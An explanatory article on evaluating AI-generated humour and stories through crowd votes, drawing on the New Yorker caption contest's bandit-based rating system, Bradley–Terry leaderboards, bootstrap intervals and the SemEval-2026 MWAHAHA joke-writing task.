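# Crowd ratings as a test of AI-generated captions, jokes and stories

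## What does it mean to test AI by crowd ratings of creative work?

Crowd rating scores work by collecting the opinions of many people, most of whom have no special training in judging it. Researchers use it to evaluate the captions, jokes and stories that AI systems write, because there is no correct answer to check them against. Much of the evidence comes from *The New Yorker* magazine's cartoon caption contest. The contest's public record holds over 250 million ratings of captions that readers sent in.

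Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. The cartoon for contest 895 shows worried aliens lost at a shopping mall. One reader wrote, "Oh sure, now you look at a map." GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, wrote, "We travel light-years, and we still need directions!" The two captions make more or less the same joke. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) prefer the reader's version because it is also about drivers who claim to know the way. That sounds right, but they already knew that the magazine's editors had picked the reader's caption, and their explanation doesn't include a way to score the two.

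### Why the usual tests fail

Most tests of AI have an answer key, such as the solution to a maths problem or a set of checks that code must pass. There is no such key for the alien cartoon. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's definition of creative work, under which a domain is creative when people in the field (editors, juries, voters) decide what its products are worth, with no fixed outside standard. By that definition even mathematics is partly creative, since mathematicians choose which work gets a prize.

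One workaround is to measure how close the machine's caption comes to a good human caption, called the reference. Translation researchers have long done this with BLEU, which counts the runs of words that a text shares with a reference, and more recently with BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning. If the map caption is the reference, "Oh sure, now you look at a mop" shares seven of its eight words but isn't a joke. The caption that the contest's voters ranked first, "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?", shares only the word "you" with the reference.

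The same thing happens in real evaluations. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) asked models to explain why captions were funny. Crowd workers preferred GPT-4's explanations to the older GPT-3's in 93% of pairs, yet GPT-3 had the slightly higher BLEU score (5.07 against 4.99). *Pun Intended* (2026) describes pun-translation systems that ranked near the bottom of a competition by BLEU and BERTScore but at the top by human evaluation. The developers partly caused this reversal by deliberately giving up literal wording to save the joke. But a good translator of puns has to do that, and it lowers both scores.

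Stories are also hard to score automatically. The basic reason, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), is that there is no single correct way to tell a story. Scoring stories without a reference text doesn't solve the problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven automatic measures with eleven kinds of human rating for short stories by people and by models, and finds little alignment overall. Two of the measures tended to fall slightly as readers' ratings of surprise and originality rose.

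A written list of criteria does better than word overlap. Spangher and colleagues compared written criteria and automatic checks with a model that learns directly from the texts and people's choices, to see how well each predicts those choices. They estimate that only 61–85% of shared preference can be put into words in humour, creative writing and peer review, compared with at least 85% in code, maths, journalism and law. Humour was fairly easy to put into words but hard to check by program. A rubric for captions could therefore predict much of what people prefer, but someone would still have to ask people which captions they like to find out whether the rubric was good.

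### The vocabulary of votes

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares pieces of work. A crowd rater is a volunteer or paid worker without special expertise, such as a reader who rates captions on the magazine's website. Robert Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, would be an expert rater.

In a *pointwise rating*, the rater sees one caption on its own. For the map caption, the choice is "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", which the contest counts as 3, 2 and 1 and then averages. This is simple, but the average can hide disagreement among raters. A caption that half the raters find funny and half find unfunny gets the same average as one that everybody finds somewhat funny. The step from 1 to 2 also may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3, which is partly why Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff (2015) avoided rating scales in *Inside Jokes*.

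They used *pairwise comparison*, which means choosing the funnier of two captions, such as the map caption and the light-years caption. (To save effort, they had workers sort five captions at a time, which yields ten pairwise comparisons.) Workers don't have to decide what "somewhat funny" means, but a single choice doesn't show whether the winner was much funnier or whether neither caption was funny.

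A *group comparison* sets one batch of captions against another, say ten captions by readers for the alien cartoon against ten by GPT-4o. In one version, Zhang and colleagues asked raters to choose the batch that was funnier overall. In the other, raters picked the best caption from each batch and compared those two. A batch with one brilliant caption and nine bad ones could easily lose the overall comparison but win the comparison of best captions.

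A *win rate* is the share of comparisons that an item or a model wins. If raters choose the light-years caption over the map caption 30 times in 100, its win rate is 30%. The figure means little without the name of the opponent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's captions won 44.5% of overall comparisons against the ten top-rated human captions and 86.8% against ten from the middle of the ranking. (The judge in that test was another AI model, GPT-4 Turbo.)

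*Reliability* is how closely a score would repeat with new raters from the same population, such as another thousand of the magazine's readers rating the map caption. A score can be reliable even when individual raters disagree. For example, raters might split 60 to 40 between the two alien captions, and the next crowd might split the same way.

*Validity* is how far a score measures what its users take it to measure. Zhang and colleagues' conference slides list the death-ray caption first among the top captions and the map caption second, but the editors chose the map caption. A perfectly repeatable measure of what the website's voters like could still be a poor measure of what editors like, or of what makes anyone laugh out loud. Hessel and colleagues warn against treating the editors' choices as ground truth for funniness, and the same caution applies to the voters' choices. Sathya, Huang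 and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, collected judgements of AI-written stories from 115 crowd readers and found that the readers' ratings changed substantially after they had reflected. Whether the first or the considered rating is the valid measure depends on what the score is for.

### How votes become training material

Votes can also change the models that write the captions. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on an enormous body of text.

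Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. To generate captions, a developer might fine-tune a general model on entries from past caption contests. The model would learn the format, but if most of the entries were mediocre, it would also learn their faults.

To train a model on people's choices, developers need pairs of captions for the same cartoon and a record of which caption in each pair people preferred. They then adjust the model to make captions like the preferred one more probable and captions like the rejected one less probable. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do this in one step, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices.

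### One set of votes, three questions

People use large collections of votes on captions to answer three different questions, which are easy to confuse.

Votes most directly measure which caption is better, but the researcher still has to assume that there are enough raters, that their taste matters for the purpose, and that they were reacting to the captions themselves. If one caption always appeared first on the page, or if raters knew that a machine wrote one of them, the votes would partly reflect the order or that knowledge.

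*Which author or model is better?* This needs all of the above, plus the assumption that the captions in the test fairly represent what each author writes. The alien cartoon is a bad example because its captions were selected differently. The contest draws about 6,000 captions in an average week, and the editors picked the map caption from a pool like that. GPT-4o's caption came from a handful that it wrote on request. If it loses, that shows GPT-4o is less funny than the best of several thousand people, which is a much weaker finding than that it is less funny than people in general. The same model might also write better captions from a different prompt, and a model that does well on this cartoon might do badly on most others.

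*Which training method is better?* To answer this, the researcher must also assume that the method caused the difference between the models. Suppose one copy of a model is trained with RLHF and another with DPO, and raters prefer the DPO copy's captions. DPO may be the better method for captions, but its settings may also have happened to suit the task, the RLHF copy may have had a weak reward model, or one of the training runs may have been lucky. Anyone who concludes that DPO is better at aligning models with human preferences in general must also assume that taste in cartoon captions can stand in for what people want from a medical answer or a news summary.

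Another million votes on the two alien captions would settle which one voters prefer, but the sample would still contain only one caption per author. Even with thousands of captions from two trained models, a comparison of training methods would rest on one training run per method. So 250 million ratings, though strong evidence about captions, can be quite weak evidence about training methods.

### From predicting funniness to generating it

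Researchers came to these questions roughly in that order. In the 2010s they used the contest to study which human-written captions people find funny. Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015), in *Humor in Collective Discourse*, took 298,224 captions for 50 cartoons and tried more than a dozen simple ways of picking the funniest, such as choosing the most negative caption or the one most typical of the set. Seven crowd workers then judged each pair of picks without knowing which method had produced them. The editors' three finalists all did better on average than every automatic method. Shahaf and colleagues worked with 16 cartoons and trained a program to choose the funnier of two captions. It was right 69% of the time when both captions told the same joke and 64% of the time for any two captions, compared with 50% for guessing.

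Radev and colleagues found that negative captions were funnier than positive ones, but Shahaf and colleagues found that the funnier version of a joke tended to be more positive. The results may differ because only Shahaf and colleagues compared versions of the same joke. In both studies, raters agreed on a clear favourite in only about a third of pairs.

Other humour research of the period used shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same problem with the same data. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020), on news headlines that people had edited to make them funny, lists several earlier tasks, including one on ranking funny tweets and one on detecting and interpreting puns. In those tasks, too, systems had to recognise or rate existing humour.

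Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and by 2023 had added results for GPT-4. It covers 704 cartoons and has three tasks. In matching, a model must pick a cartoon's caption from five, four of which belong to other cartoons. In quality ranking, it must tell a highly rated caption from an ordinary one for the same cartoon. In explanation, it must say why a caption is funny, and crowd workers compare its answer with a person's. GPT-4, working from written descriptions of the cartoons, matched captions correctly 84.5% of the time, against 94% for three people who saw the pictures. The workers preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in about two-thirds of pairs.

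Quality ranking does have an answer key, made up of other people's preferences, and scores depend a good deal on whose preferences are used. The three people picked the crowd's favourite 83.7% of the time but the editors' favourite only 64.6% of the time. Part of that gap may come from how the team built the pairs, because the early contests had no crowd ratings and some of the "ordinary" captions there may have been quite good. More strangely, a model that read the captions without being told what was in the cartoon picked the editors' favourite 64.5% of the time. Three people are a small sample, but a model can evidently score as well as a person on this part of the test without understanding the joke.

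In 2024 Zhang and colleagues released the contest's ratings of over 2.2 million captions for 365 cartoons, and shifted the test from recognising funny captions to writing them. They used the benchmark to compare models with contestants and training methods with each other. Meanwhile, models were getting better at the recognition test. GPT-4 Turbo could choose the better of two captions about 70% of the time, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of deliberately hard questions, required models to find one top-ten caption among captions ranked from 1000 to 1009.

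Radev and colleagues released their captions in 2015 partly so that others could hold a shared task on detecting funniness. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first shared task on general joke writing, in which 37 teams entered systems and people voted on pairs of their outputs.

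## How does the New Yorker caption contest turn votes into a ranking?

Readers of *The New Yorker* vote twice on each contest cartoon. They first rate thousands of captions one at a time, and an algorithm ranks the captions by average rating. The editors then choose three finalists, which don't have to come from the top of the ranking, and readers vote for the winner. The ratings in the public record come from the first vote, not the one that decides the winner.

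### From cartoon to winner

Rachel Aster Perlman, the magazine's deputy cartoon editor, explains the procedure in a newsletter interview that the blog post *New Yorker Yacks and Yucks* reprints. Perlman and the cartoon editor, Emma Allen, choose a picture from the drawings that cartoonists submit every week. Some of these are cartoons whose own captions didn't quite work. Usually one thing in the picture is odd and one character is talking about it.

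Readers then send in captions through the website or Instagram. Perlman puts the number at about 4,000 a week. Attempted Bloggery's *Annals of Captioning* (2026), a blog post by a recent finalist, says 5,000 to 10,000 people enter. The collection that Zhang and colleagues released averages about 6,000 captions per cartoon.

After the editors filter the entries, the remaining captions go online for rating. A visitor sees the cartoon with one caption, rates the caption on the three-point scale, and then gets another. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) reproduces an early version of the page, with instructions to rate as many captions as visitors liked and a warning that "five is too few and five thousand is way too many".

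When the rating ends, Perlman and Allen look at the top hundred or so captions and pick three finalists. The magazine prints these, and readers vote online for their favourite. Perlman says this vote alone decides the winner. Zhang and colleagues write that the editors make the final decisions, which is true of the finalists but apparently not of the winner. When Mankoff was cartoon editor, he told Palm Beach ArtsPaper, in *New Yorker cartoon editor offers caption contest before Boca festival*, that he also combined the crowd's ranking with what the editors liked.

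The editors also consider things a rater can't easily see, such as how many people sent in the same joke. Hundreds of people submitted "card shark" for a drawing of a hammerhead playing poker, and Perlman didn't want it, partly because it was a pun and partly because it wasn't unique. If fewer than five people send exactly the same good joke, the earliest sender becomes the finalist. A rater who sees "card shark" for the first time might reasonably click "funny", so a common joke could do well in the crowd ranking and still have no chance of appearing in the magazine.

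The crowd and the editors had different favourites for the alien cartoon. One table in Zhang and colleagues' paper labels the crowd's favourite, the death-ray caption, the "Human Winner". A claim that a model lost to "the winning caption" could refer to either favourite, so it is worth checking which one the comparison used.

### What the record contains

Zhang and colleagues' dataset holds 284,183,913 ratings, which works out at about 780,000 for each of its 365 contests and 129 per caption.

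The mean rating is 1.214 on a scale where 1 is "unfunny", 2 is "somewhat funny" and 3 is "funny". An average that low means that between 79% and 89% of ratings were "unfunny", depending on how the rest were split between "somewhat funny" and "funny". Perlman's explanation is that people are "cruel and self-serving". Even the ten best captions in each contest average only 1.824, so a large share of raters can find a caption unfunny even when it ranks above 99% of its rivals.

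A few contests collected ratings differently. According to NEXT's *Crowdsourcing interface*, a guide to the data from the project that runs the voting software, contests 508 and 509 switched to the top 25 captions in the second half of the week. Raters in those contests also made pairwise comparisons. Contest 560 asked some raters how original a caption was, but the data file for that question keeps the usual column names, so its "funny" column counts votes for "very original". A program that reads every file in the same way will therefore count these originality votes as votes for funniness.

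### Choosing which caption to show next

Since November 2015, the contest has used an algorithm that shows poorly rated captions less often, according to Isthmus' *High tech humor*. If the website showed captions at random, most ratings would go to captions that nearly everybody dislikes. Before the algorithm was introduced, a staff member spent about eight hours a week reading some 5,000 entries, according to WPR's *How a UW-Madison professor's algorithm helps find The New Yorker's cartoon caption*.

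Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different unknown rates. Every pull on a bad machine costs money, but the gambler can only find out which machines are bad by pulling them. In the contest, each caption is a machine and each rating is a pull. The algorithm has to divide a limited number of ratings between captions that look good so far and captions with too few ratings to judge.

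One solution is to give every caption the benefit of the doubt. For each caption, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound, a high but still believable guess at its true average, and shows the caption whose bound is highest. Zhang and colleagues describe the contest's algorithm as a rule of this type. A common textbook version is:

score = average + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *N*)

The *average* is the caption's mean rating so far, with "unfunny" counted as 0, "somewhat funny" as ½ and "funny" as 1. *N* is the number of ratings this caption has received, and *t* is the total for all captions. The square root is the benefit of the doubt, a bonus that shrinks as the caption collects ratings. The bonus grows while other captions collect them, but only slowly, because it depends on ln *t*, the natural logarithm of *t*. A number larger than 2 would make the bonus larger. Since the formula divides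 by *N*, a caption needs at least one rating before it has a score.

In this example, where all the ratings are invented, the death-ray caption for the alien cartoon is first rated "somewhat funny", the map caption is rated "funny", and the version with "mop" in place of "map" is rated "unfunny". The table shows what happens next, with each score written as the average plus the benefit of the doubt.

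| Ratings so far | Death rays | Map | Mop | Shown next | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 + 1.48 = 1.98 | 1.00 + 1.48 = 2.48 | 0.00 + 1.48 = 1.48 | Map | unfunny |
| 4 | 0.50 + 1.67 = 2.17 | 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0.00 + 1.67 = 1.67 | Death rays | funny |
| 5 | 0.75 + 1.27 = 2.02 | 0.50 + 1.27 = 1.77 | 0.00 + 1.79 = 1.79 | Death rays | somewhat funny |
| 6 | 0.67 + 1.09 = 1.76 | 0.50 + 1.34 = 1.84 | 0.00 + 1.89 = 1.89 | Mop | unfunny |
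| 7 | 0.67 + 1.14 = 1.81 | 0.50 + 1.39 = 1.89 | 0.00 + 1.39 = 1.39 | Map | |

After six ratings, the mop caption has the worst average but the highest score, because only one person has rated it. It is therefore shown again, gets another poor rating and falls well behind. If voting continued, it would appear less and less often but never disappear completely. By the end of a contest with 780,000 ratings, the benefit of the doubt would be about 0.57 for a caption with 85 ratings and 0.18 for one with 821.

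The rule uses only the ratings, not the text of the captions, so it would work just as well in any language. It does have to be fast. *NEXT* (Jamieson, Jain and colleagues, 2015) describes the contest's software, which stores the answer, updates the statistics and chooses another caption each time a visitor clicks. People notice a delay of more than about 400 milliseconds, and the network may use up most of that, leaving 50 to 100 milliseconds for the calculation. Updating the statistics less often would leave more time to choose each caption carefully, but the choice would then depend on out-of-date ratings.

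They also tested whether adaptive sampling, which uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next, reduces the number of answers needed from real people. They took 25 captions for one cartoon and paid 1,250 workers to compare 25 pairs each, with one of five algorithms choosing each pair. For the leading captions, two adaptive methods, an upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling, gave estimates with about half the uncertainty of the other three, one of which picked pairs at random. Halving uncertainty normally takes four times as many answers, so these two methods could reach the same confidence as the others with about a quarter of the data.

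### A tighter bound for bad captions

The textbook rule makes the same allowance for uncertainty in the averages of any two captions with the same number of ratings. This wastes ratings, because most captions are bad and raters mostly agree that they are. When nearly all of a caption's ratings are 0, they vary so little that fewer are needed to estimate its average accurately.

Mankoff and colleagues designed their algorithm, lil-KLUCB, around this fact. Its upper bound is the largest possible true average *m* that satisfies

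*D*(*a*, *m*) ≤ *c* ÷ *N*, where *D*(*a*, *m*) = *a* ln(*a*/*m*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*))

Here *a* is the average so far, *N* is again the number of ratings, and *c* depends on how much confidence the designer wants. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the KL in the name), measures how surprising an average of *a* would be if the true average were *m*. Suppose a caption averages 0.05 after 85 ratings. At 95% confidence (*c* of about 3), a standard bound that assumes nothing about the variation puts the true average below 0.18, while the KL bound puts it below 0.13. The actual algorithm uses a somewhat larger *c* because it recalculates the bounds after every round, and each recalculation is another chance to be wrong.

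It also chooses captions in pairs. After showing every caption once, it finds the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound, collects a rating for each, and repeats. It stops when the leader's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound.

In simulations with 1,000 invented captions, the KL bounds needed roughly 20–30% fewer ratings to find the best one. Mankoff and colleagues also replayed real ratings from two contests. In contest 512, where the best caption averaged 0.8 out of 1, the KL version did clearly better than the older methods. In contest 558, where the best averaged 0.536, it did about as well as they did, because ratings that average near the middle of the scale can vary almost as much as the older bounds assume. NEXT's guide lists an older rule, Lil'UCB, for the earlier contests and KL-LUCB for later ones.

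The contest probably doesn't collect enough ratings in an ordinary week to meet the stopping condition. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) uses averages from a contest with 9,061 captions to simulate a standard algorithm of the same family. That algorithm needed several million ratings just to guarantee a caption within about 0.32 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding a good caption took far less data than proving it was good. So the ranking at the end of the week is a good estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the top caption is the best.

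### How far to trust a rank

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the top 5% of captions receive about 821 ratings each and the bottom half about 85 each. In a contest with 6,000 captions, the top 300 therefore get almost as many ratings as the bottom 3,000 combined.

To see what this does to the ranking, one needs the *standard error*, which is roughly how far an average would typically land from the one that an unlimited number of similar raters would produce. It equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings (how widely they spread) divided by the square root of the number of ratings. Assume a standard deviation of 0.6 on the three-point scale:

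| | Ratings per caption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 821 | 0.02 |
| Bottom half | 85 | 0.065 |
| Any caption, if all had equal shares | 129 | 0.053 |

The algorithm makes the average ratings of the top captions more than twice as precise as they would be if every caption got the same number of ratings, and those of the bottom captions only slightly less precise. Rating all 6,000 captions as precisely as the top ones would take about 4.9 million ratings a week.

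The standard deviation of 0.6 is a simplification. A caption that averages 1.1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.44, because nearly all its ratings must be 1s, while a caption that averages 1.8 could easily have a standard deviation of 0.75 or more. The true errors are therefore somewhat smaller than the table suggests for low-rated captions and somewhat larger for high-rated ones, but not by enough to change what follows.

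A typical top-ten caption scores 1.82, which is 0.61 above the overall mean of 1.21. Even if a caption at the mean has only 85 ratings, the standard error of the difference between the two is about 0.07, so the gap is about nine times the error. An average caption will therefore almost never reach the top ten through luck in the ratings.

The ranking is less reliable for captions with similar averages. If two captions have 821 ratings each, their averages must differ by about 0.06 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Several captions near the top may easily be closer than that. Lower down, the ranks mean almost nothing. If 3,000 captions have averages spread evenly between 1.0 and 1.2, an error of 0.065 in one caption's average moves it by nearly a thousand places. So it makes sense to test whether a model can tell a top-ten caption from one ranked around 1000, as BIG-Bench Extra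 Hard does, but not whether it can tell number 1000 from number 1009.

Jamieson and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty, even with only 25 captions. Across the five algorithms they used, three different captions came first. The upper-confidence-bound rule gave its top two captions win rates of 65.3% and 64.5%, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 points on each. When 1,497 other people voted for their favourite among the eight best captions, the caption it had ranked second won with 21.5% of the votes.

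### Lucky winners and unlucky losers

The caption with the highest average rating is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. Suppose that 3,000 captions were all equally funny, with a true average of 1.2, and that each received 85 ratings. The highest average would typically be about three and a half standard errors above 1.2, or around 1.43, even though that caption was no funnier than the rest.

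Adaptive sampling reduces this problem at the top. A caption that gets a few lucky ratings is shown more often, and the additional ratings pull its average back towards its true value. Some overestimation remains. If ten captions with 821 ratings each were really tied for first place, the apparent winner's average would be about 0.03 too high. That hardly matters when comparing the winner with captions in the middle of the ranking, but it could account for the winner's entire lead over the runner-up.

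Bad luck doesn't correct itself in the same way, because a caption with poor early ratings gets few later ones. Suppose half of raters find a caption funny (3) and half find it unfunny (1), so its true average is 2. A crude algorithm shows it once, then a second time only if the first rater liked it. Half the time the caption gets a single 1. A quarter of the time it gets two 3s, and a quarter of the time it gets a 3 and a 1, which average 2. On average it scores ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75. Every rating is honest, but the score is too low because a second rating can lower a first rating of 3 but never gets the chance to raise a first rating of 1.

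The contest's algorithm is much less crude. Each caption in the bottom half gets about 85 ratings, so the effect on the averages should usually be small, although some decent captions probably rank lower than they deserve. Pooling the ratings causes a separate distortion. The top 5% of captions receive nearly a third of all ratings, so averaging over all ratings makes the typical caption look funnier than giving each caption equal weight does.

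According to NEXT's notes on the data, the randomly collected ratings are unbiased and the adaptively collected ones are biased. Researchers can compare the two using contests 497 to 519 and contest 559, which used both kinds of sampling, and contest 540, which used no adaptive sampling. These contests are a small part of the record, and most date from the system's first years.

### Who does the rating?

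The raters are visitors to *The New Yorker*'s website who choose to judge cartoon captions, so they are not a random sample even of the magazine's readers. For each rating, the software stores when it asked the question and how long the person took to answer, but NEXT's notes list no information about age, country or taste. A person who comes back later gets a new ID, so you can't tell from the IDs how many people gave the 284 million ratings. More votes from the same kind of reader shrink the standard error, but they can't show whether teenagers, or people who have never opened the magazine, would laugh at the death-ray caption.

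Some raters are also contestants, who have a reason to mark other people's captions down. This probably lowers the averages more than it changes the order, because the algorithm decides which caption a visitor sees. A contestant who clicks "unfunny" every time spreads the low ratings over many rivals, and can't look up a particular caption to vote for it. An organised group might do more harm. Robert Nowak, the engineer whose team built the system, told WPR that it includes safeguards against malicious voting, but he didn't describe them.

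In 2026 the contest still seems to work in much the same way. In *A Lovely Harmless Monster*, mattbee describes rating hundreds of captions as an entrant in contest 985, and Attempted Bloggery's author reached the final of contest 969 and came third in the readers' vote. Perlman's interview describes the same three-point scale but gives no details of the "algorithm" that helps to sort the captions, so the current rule may differ from the ones that produced the 365 rankings in the dataset.

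## How do head-to-head votes become a leaderboard?

The caption contest ranks individual captions by their ratings, while AI leaderboards rank the systems that write the text, usually by pairwise comparison. Two systems write a joke or a story for the same prompt, and a voter picks the better one without knowing which system wrote which. A formula then turns thousands of these votes into one score per system.

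Win rates alone are not enough to rank systems, because they depend on the opponents, and on a board with hundreds of systems many pairs are never compared. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### One strength per competitor

Suppose voters prefer model A's jokes to model B's in 60 of 100 votes, and B's to C's in 60 of 100, but haven't compared A's with C's. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both comparisons. If one quality, such as funniness, decides the votes, it is natural to multiply the odds, so A should beat C by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time.

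The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption for every pair. It gives each competitor a positive strength *s*, and the odds between two competitors are the ratio of their strengths:

chance that A beats C = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(C))

It is easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, θ, because ratios then become differences:

chance that A beats C = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ(A) − θ(C)))

If B's θ is 0, A's is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and C's is about −0.41. The predictions depend only on the differences between these numbers, so adding 5 to all three would leave every prediction the same.

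Now A and C meet, and A wins only 60 of 100 votes. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the computer looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The probability of all 300 votes together is the *likelihood*. Its logarithm is a sum with one part for each pair, and the part for A and B is

60 × ln(chance that A beats B) + 40 × ln(chance that B beats A)

At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which makes the answer easy to check. A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80. The example is symmetrical, so B stays at 0 and we only need to find the gap between neighbours.

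| Gap tried | A's expected wins against B | A's expected wins against C | Total (actual: 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 55.0 | 59.9 | 114.9 |
| 0.27 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 120.0 |
| 0.41 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 129.2 |

The best-fitting gap is 0.27, which makes the 300 votes about three and a half times as probable as a gap of 0.41 does. It is a compromise, because in the fitted model A beats B slightly less often than it did in the actual votes and beats C slightly more often.

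Because the fitted strengths are a compromise, they can hide clear preferences between pairs of models. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. This could happen if the three models wrote different kinds of joke and voters differed in taste. Every model would then have 100 wins, so the fitted strengths would be equal and the leaderboard would show a three-way tie, even though no match was close to even.

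### From strengths to points

Leaderboards usually show strengths on a scale borrowed from Elo, the chess rating system. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI data agents, gives the standard formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. To get from θ to points, you multiply by 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174, and add a constant such as 1000. In the example A gets 1047, B 1000 and C 953. (Some descriptions of the conversion say only "400 × θ", which is right if θ is a logarithm to base 10 but overstates the gaps if it is a natural logarithm, as here.)

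True Elo ratings change after every game, so the order of the games matters. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. The skill of a fixed version of a language model stays the same, so a leaderboard can use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate scores from all the votes at once. Many AI scores labelled "Elo" are Bradley–Terry scores.

The constant is arbitrary. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard for general chat, fixes the model Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. Chatbot Arena, a much larger leaderboard, fixed a different model at 1,114. So a rating of 1,100 on one board can't be compared with a rating of 1,100 on the other. A rating also doesn't show whether a system is funny, because a system that told terrible jokes would still come first if all the others told worse ones.

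The size of a lead depends on how the analyst counts ties. Suppose A wins 45 votes, B wins 25 and 30 are ties. If the analyst discards the ties, A wins 64% of the remaining votes and leads by 102 points. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, A wins 60% and leads by 70. Chatbot Arena in effect used the second method, by counting each win twice and each tie as one win for each side. Scale AI's voters can choose between "both good" and "both bad", but the formula counts both as ordinary ties.

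### Intervals and shared ranks

Analysts often use the *bootstrap* to estimate how much a rating depends on chance. The computer draws 300 votes at random from the 300 real ones, putting each vote back each time, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the strengths and repeats the process thousands of times. *GraphForge* (2026), a study of AI agents for office work, does it 10,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of a system's ratings is its confidence interval.

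With 100 votes per pair, the intervals in the example would be roughly 1014 to 1080 for A, 967 to 1033 for B and 920 to 986 for C. A's interval overlaps B's, and B's overlaps C's, but A's is entirely above C's. A common rule gives each system a rank of one plus the number of systems whose intervals are entirely above its own, so A and B share first place and C comes second. C's rank is a little misleading, since C can't be told apart from B, which is first.

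The bootstrap treats votes as independent draws from a larger population. If all 300 votes were about jokes on the same headline, the interval would show how firmly voters preferred A's joke on that headline, but not how A would do on other headlines. GraphForge deals with this in one comparison by resampling whole tasks instead of single votes. Multiple votes by the same person can cause the same problem.

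### MWAHAHA: a joke contest that ended in a tie

SemEval-2026 Task 1, the shared task on joke writing, used this method. The task is called MWAHAHA, for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". Its organisers, Castro and colleagues, report that 309 people registered and 37 teams submitted systems for the final evaluation.

MWAHAHA's organisers wanted new jokes. When Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes in 2023, more than 90% were repeats of the same 25, as *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) recounts. Voters who hadn't heard those 25 might still like them. The organisers therefore required each joke either to contain two specific words that rarely occur together or to relate to a given news headline. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), the task's home page, explains that this makes it difficult to find a ready-made joke on the web.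 However, a system could still fit an old joke to a new headline.

Teams could enter jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. They could also enter two English contests for captioning GIFs, which are short silent animations, in at most 20 words. In one contest the system got only the GIF, and in the other it also got the beginning of a caption to complete.

Voting ran from 3 to 21 February 2026. Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, reminded the teams that they couldn't vote and kept the leaderboard hidden until the end. Anyone else online could take part, and according to MWAHAHA's *Results*, the organisers also paid raters through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Voters saw two texts written for the same input and chose the funnier one or skipped the pair. The organisers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, calculated bootstrap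 intervals and applied the ranking rule described above.

They also entered their own baseline, which used simple prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model from 2025. It tied for first place in every subtask. Most of the elaborate systems that scored higher did so only slightly, with overlapping intervals. In JST_SB and Castro's *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), an exchange in the task's discussion group, Castro told one team it was first "along with 8 other systems (including the baseline)".

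For their entry, one of the more elaborate, Tikhonov and Ivanov had three stronger models write 50 candidate jokes for each input. They removed near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules, then chose among the rest with a program they had trained on people's votes about other jokes. The entry ranked first in English with a rating of 1041 and an interval from 1009 to 1064. Against a system rated 1000, which is probably near the middle of the field, it would win about 56% of votes, or between 51% and 59% at the ends of the interval.

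The same team had a higher rating in Spanish, 1091, but placed only second, because a rating depends on the rest of the field. Likewise, in English the team ranked second in the trial round with 1081 points, according to the organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), but first in the final with 40 points fewer.

The trial also produced an interval from −1445 to 455 for one Spanish system, probably because the system lost every vote in some of the bootstrap samples. In such a sample the likelihood has no maximum, because lowering the system's estimated strength always makes its defeats slightly more probable, and the software stops at some very low number. An interval like that mainly means there were too few votes.

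Systems that tied for first place may not have been equally funny. The interval around 1041 is about as wide as you would expect from 600 independent votes per system. If one system's true win rate against the baseline were 54%, it would take around 600 votes between those two alone just to shrink the margin of error to the size of the lead. The contest could therefore easily have missed a small advantage, though it would probably have detected a large one, which is presumably what the teams that built complicated systems were hoping for.

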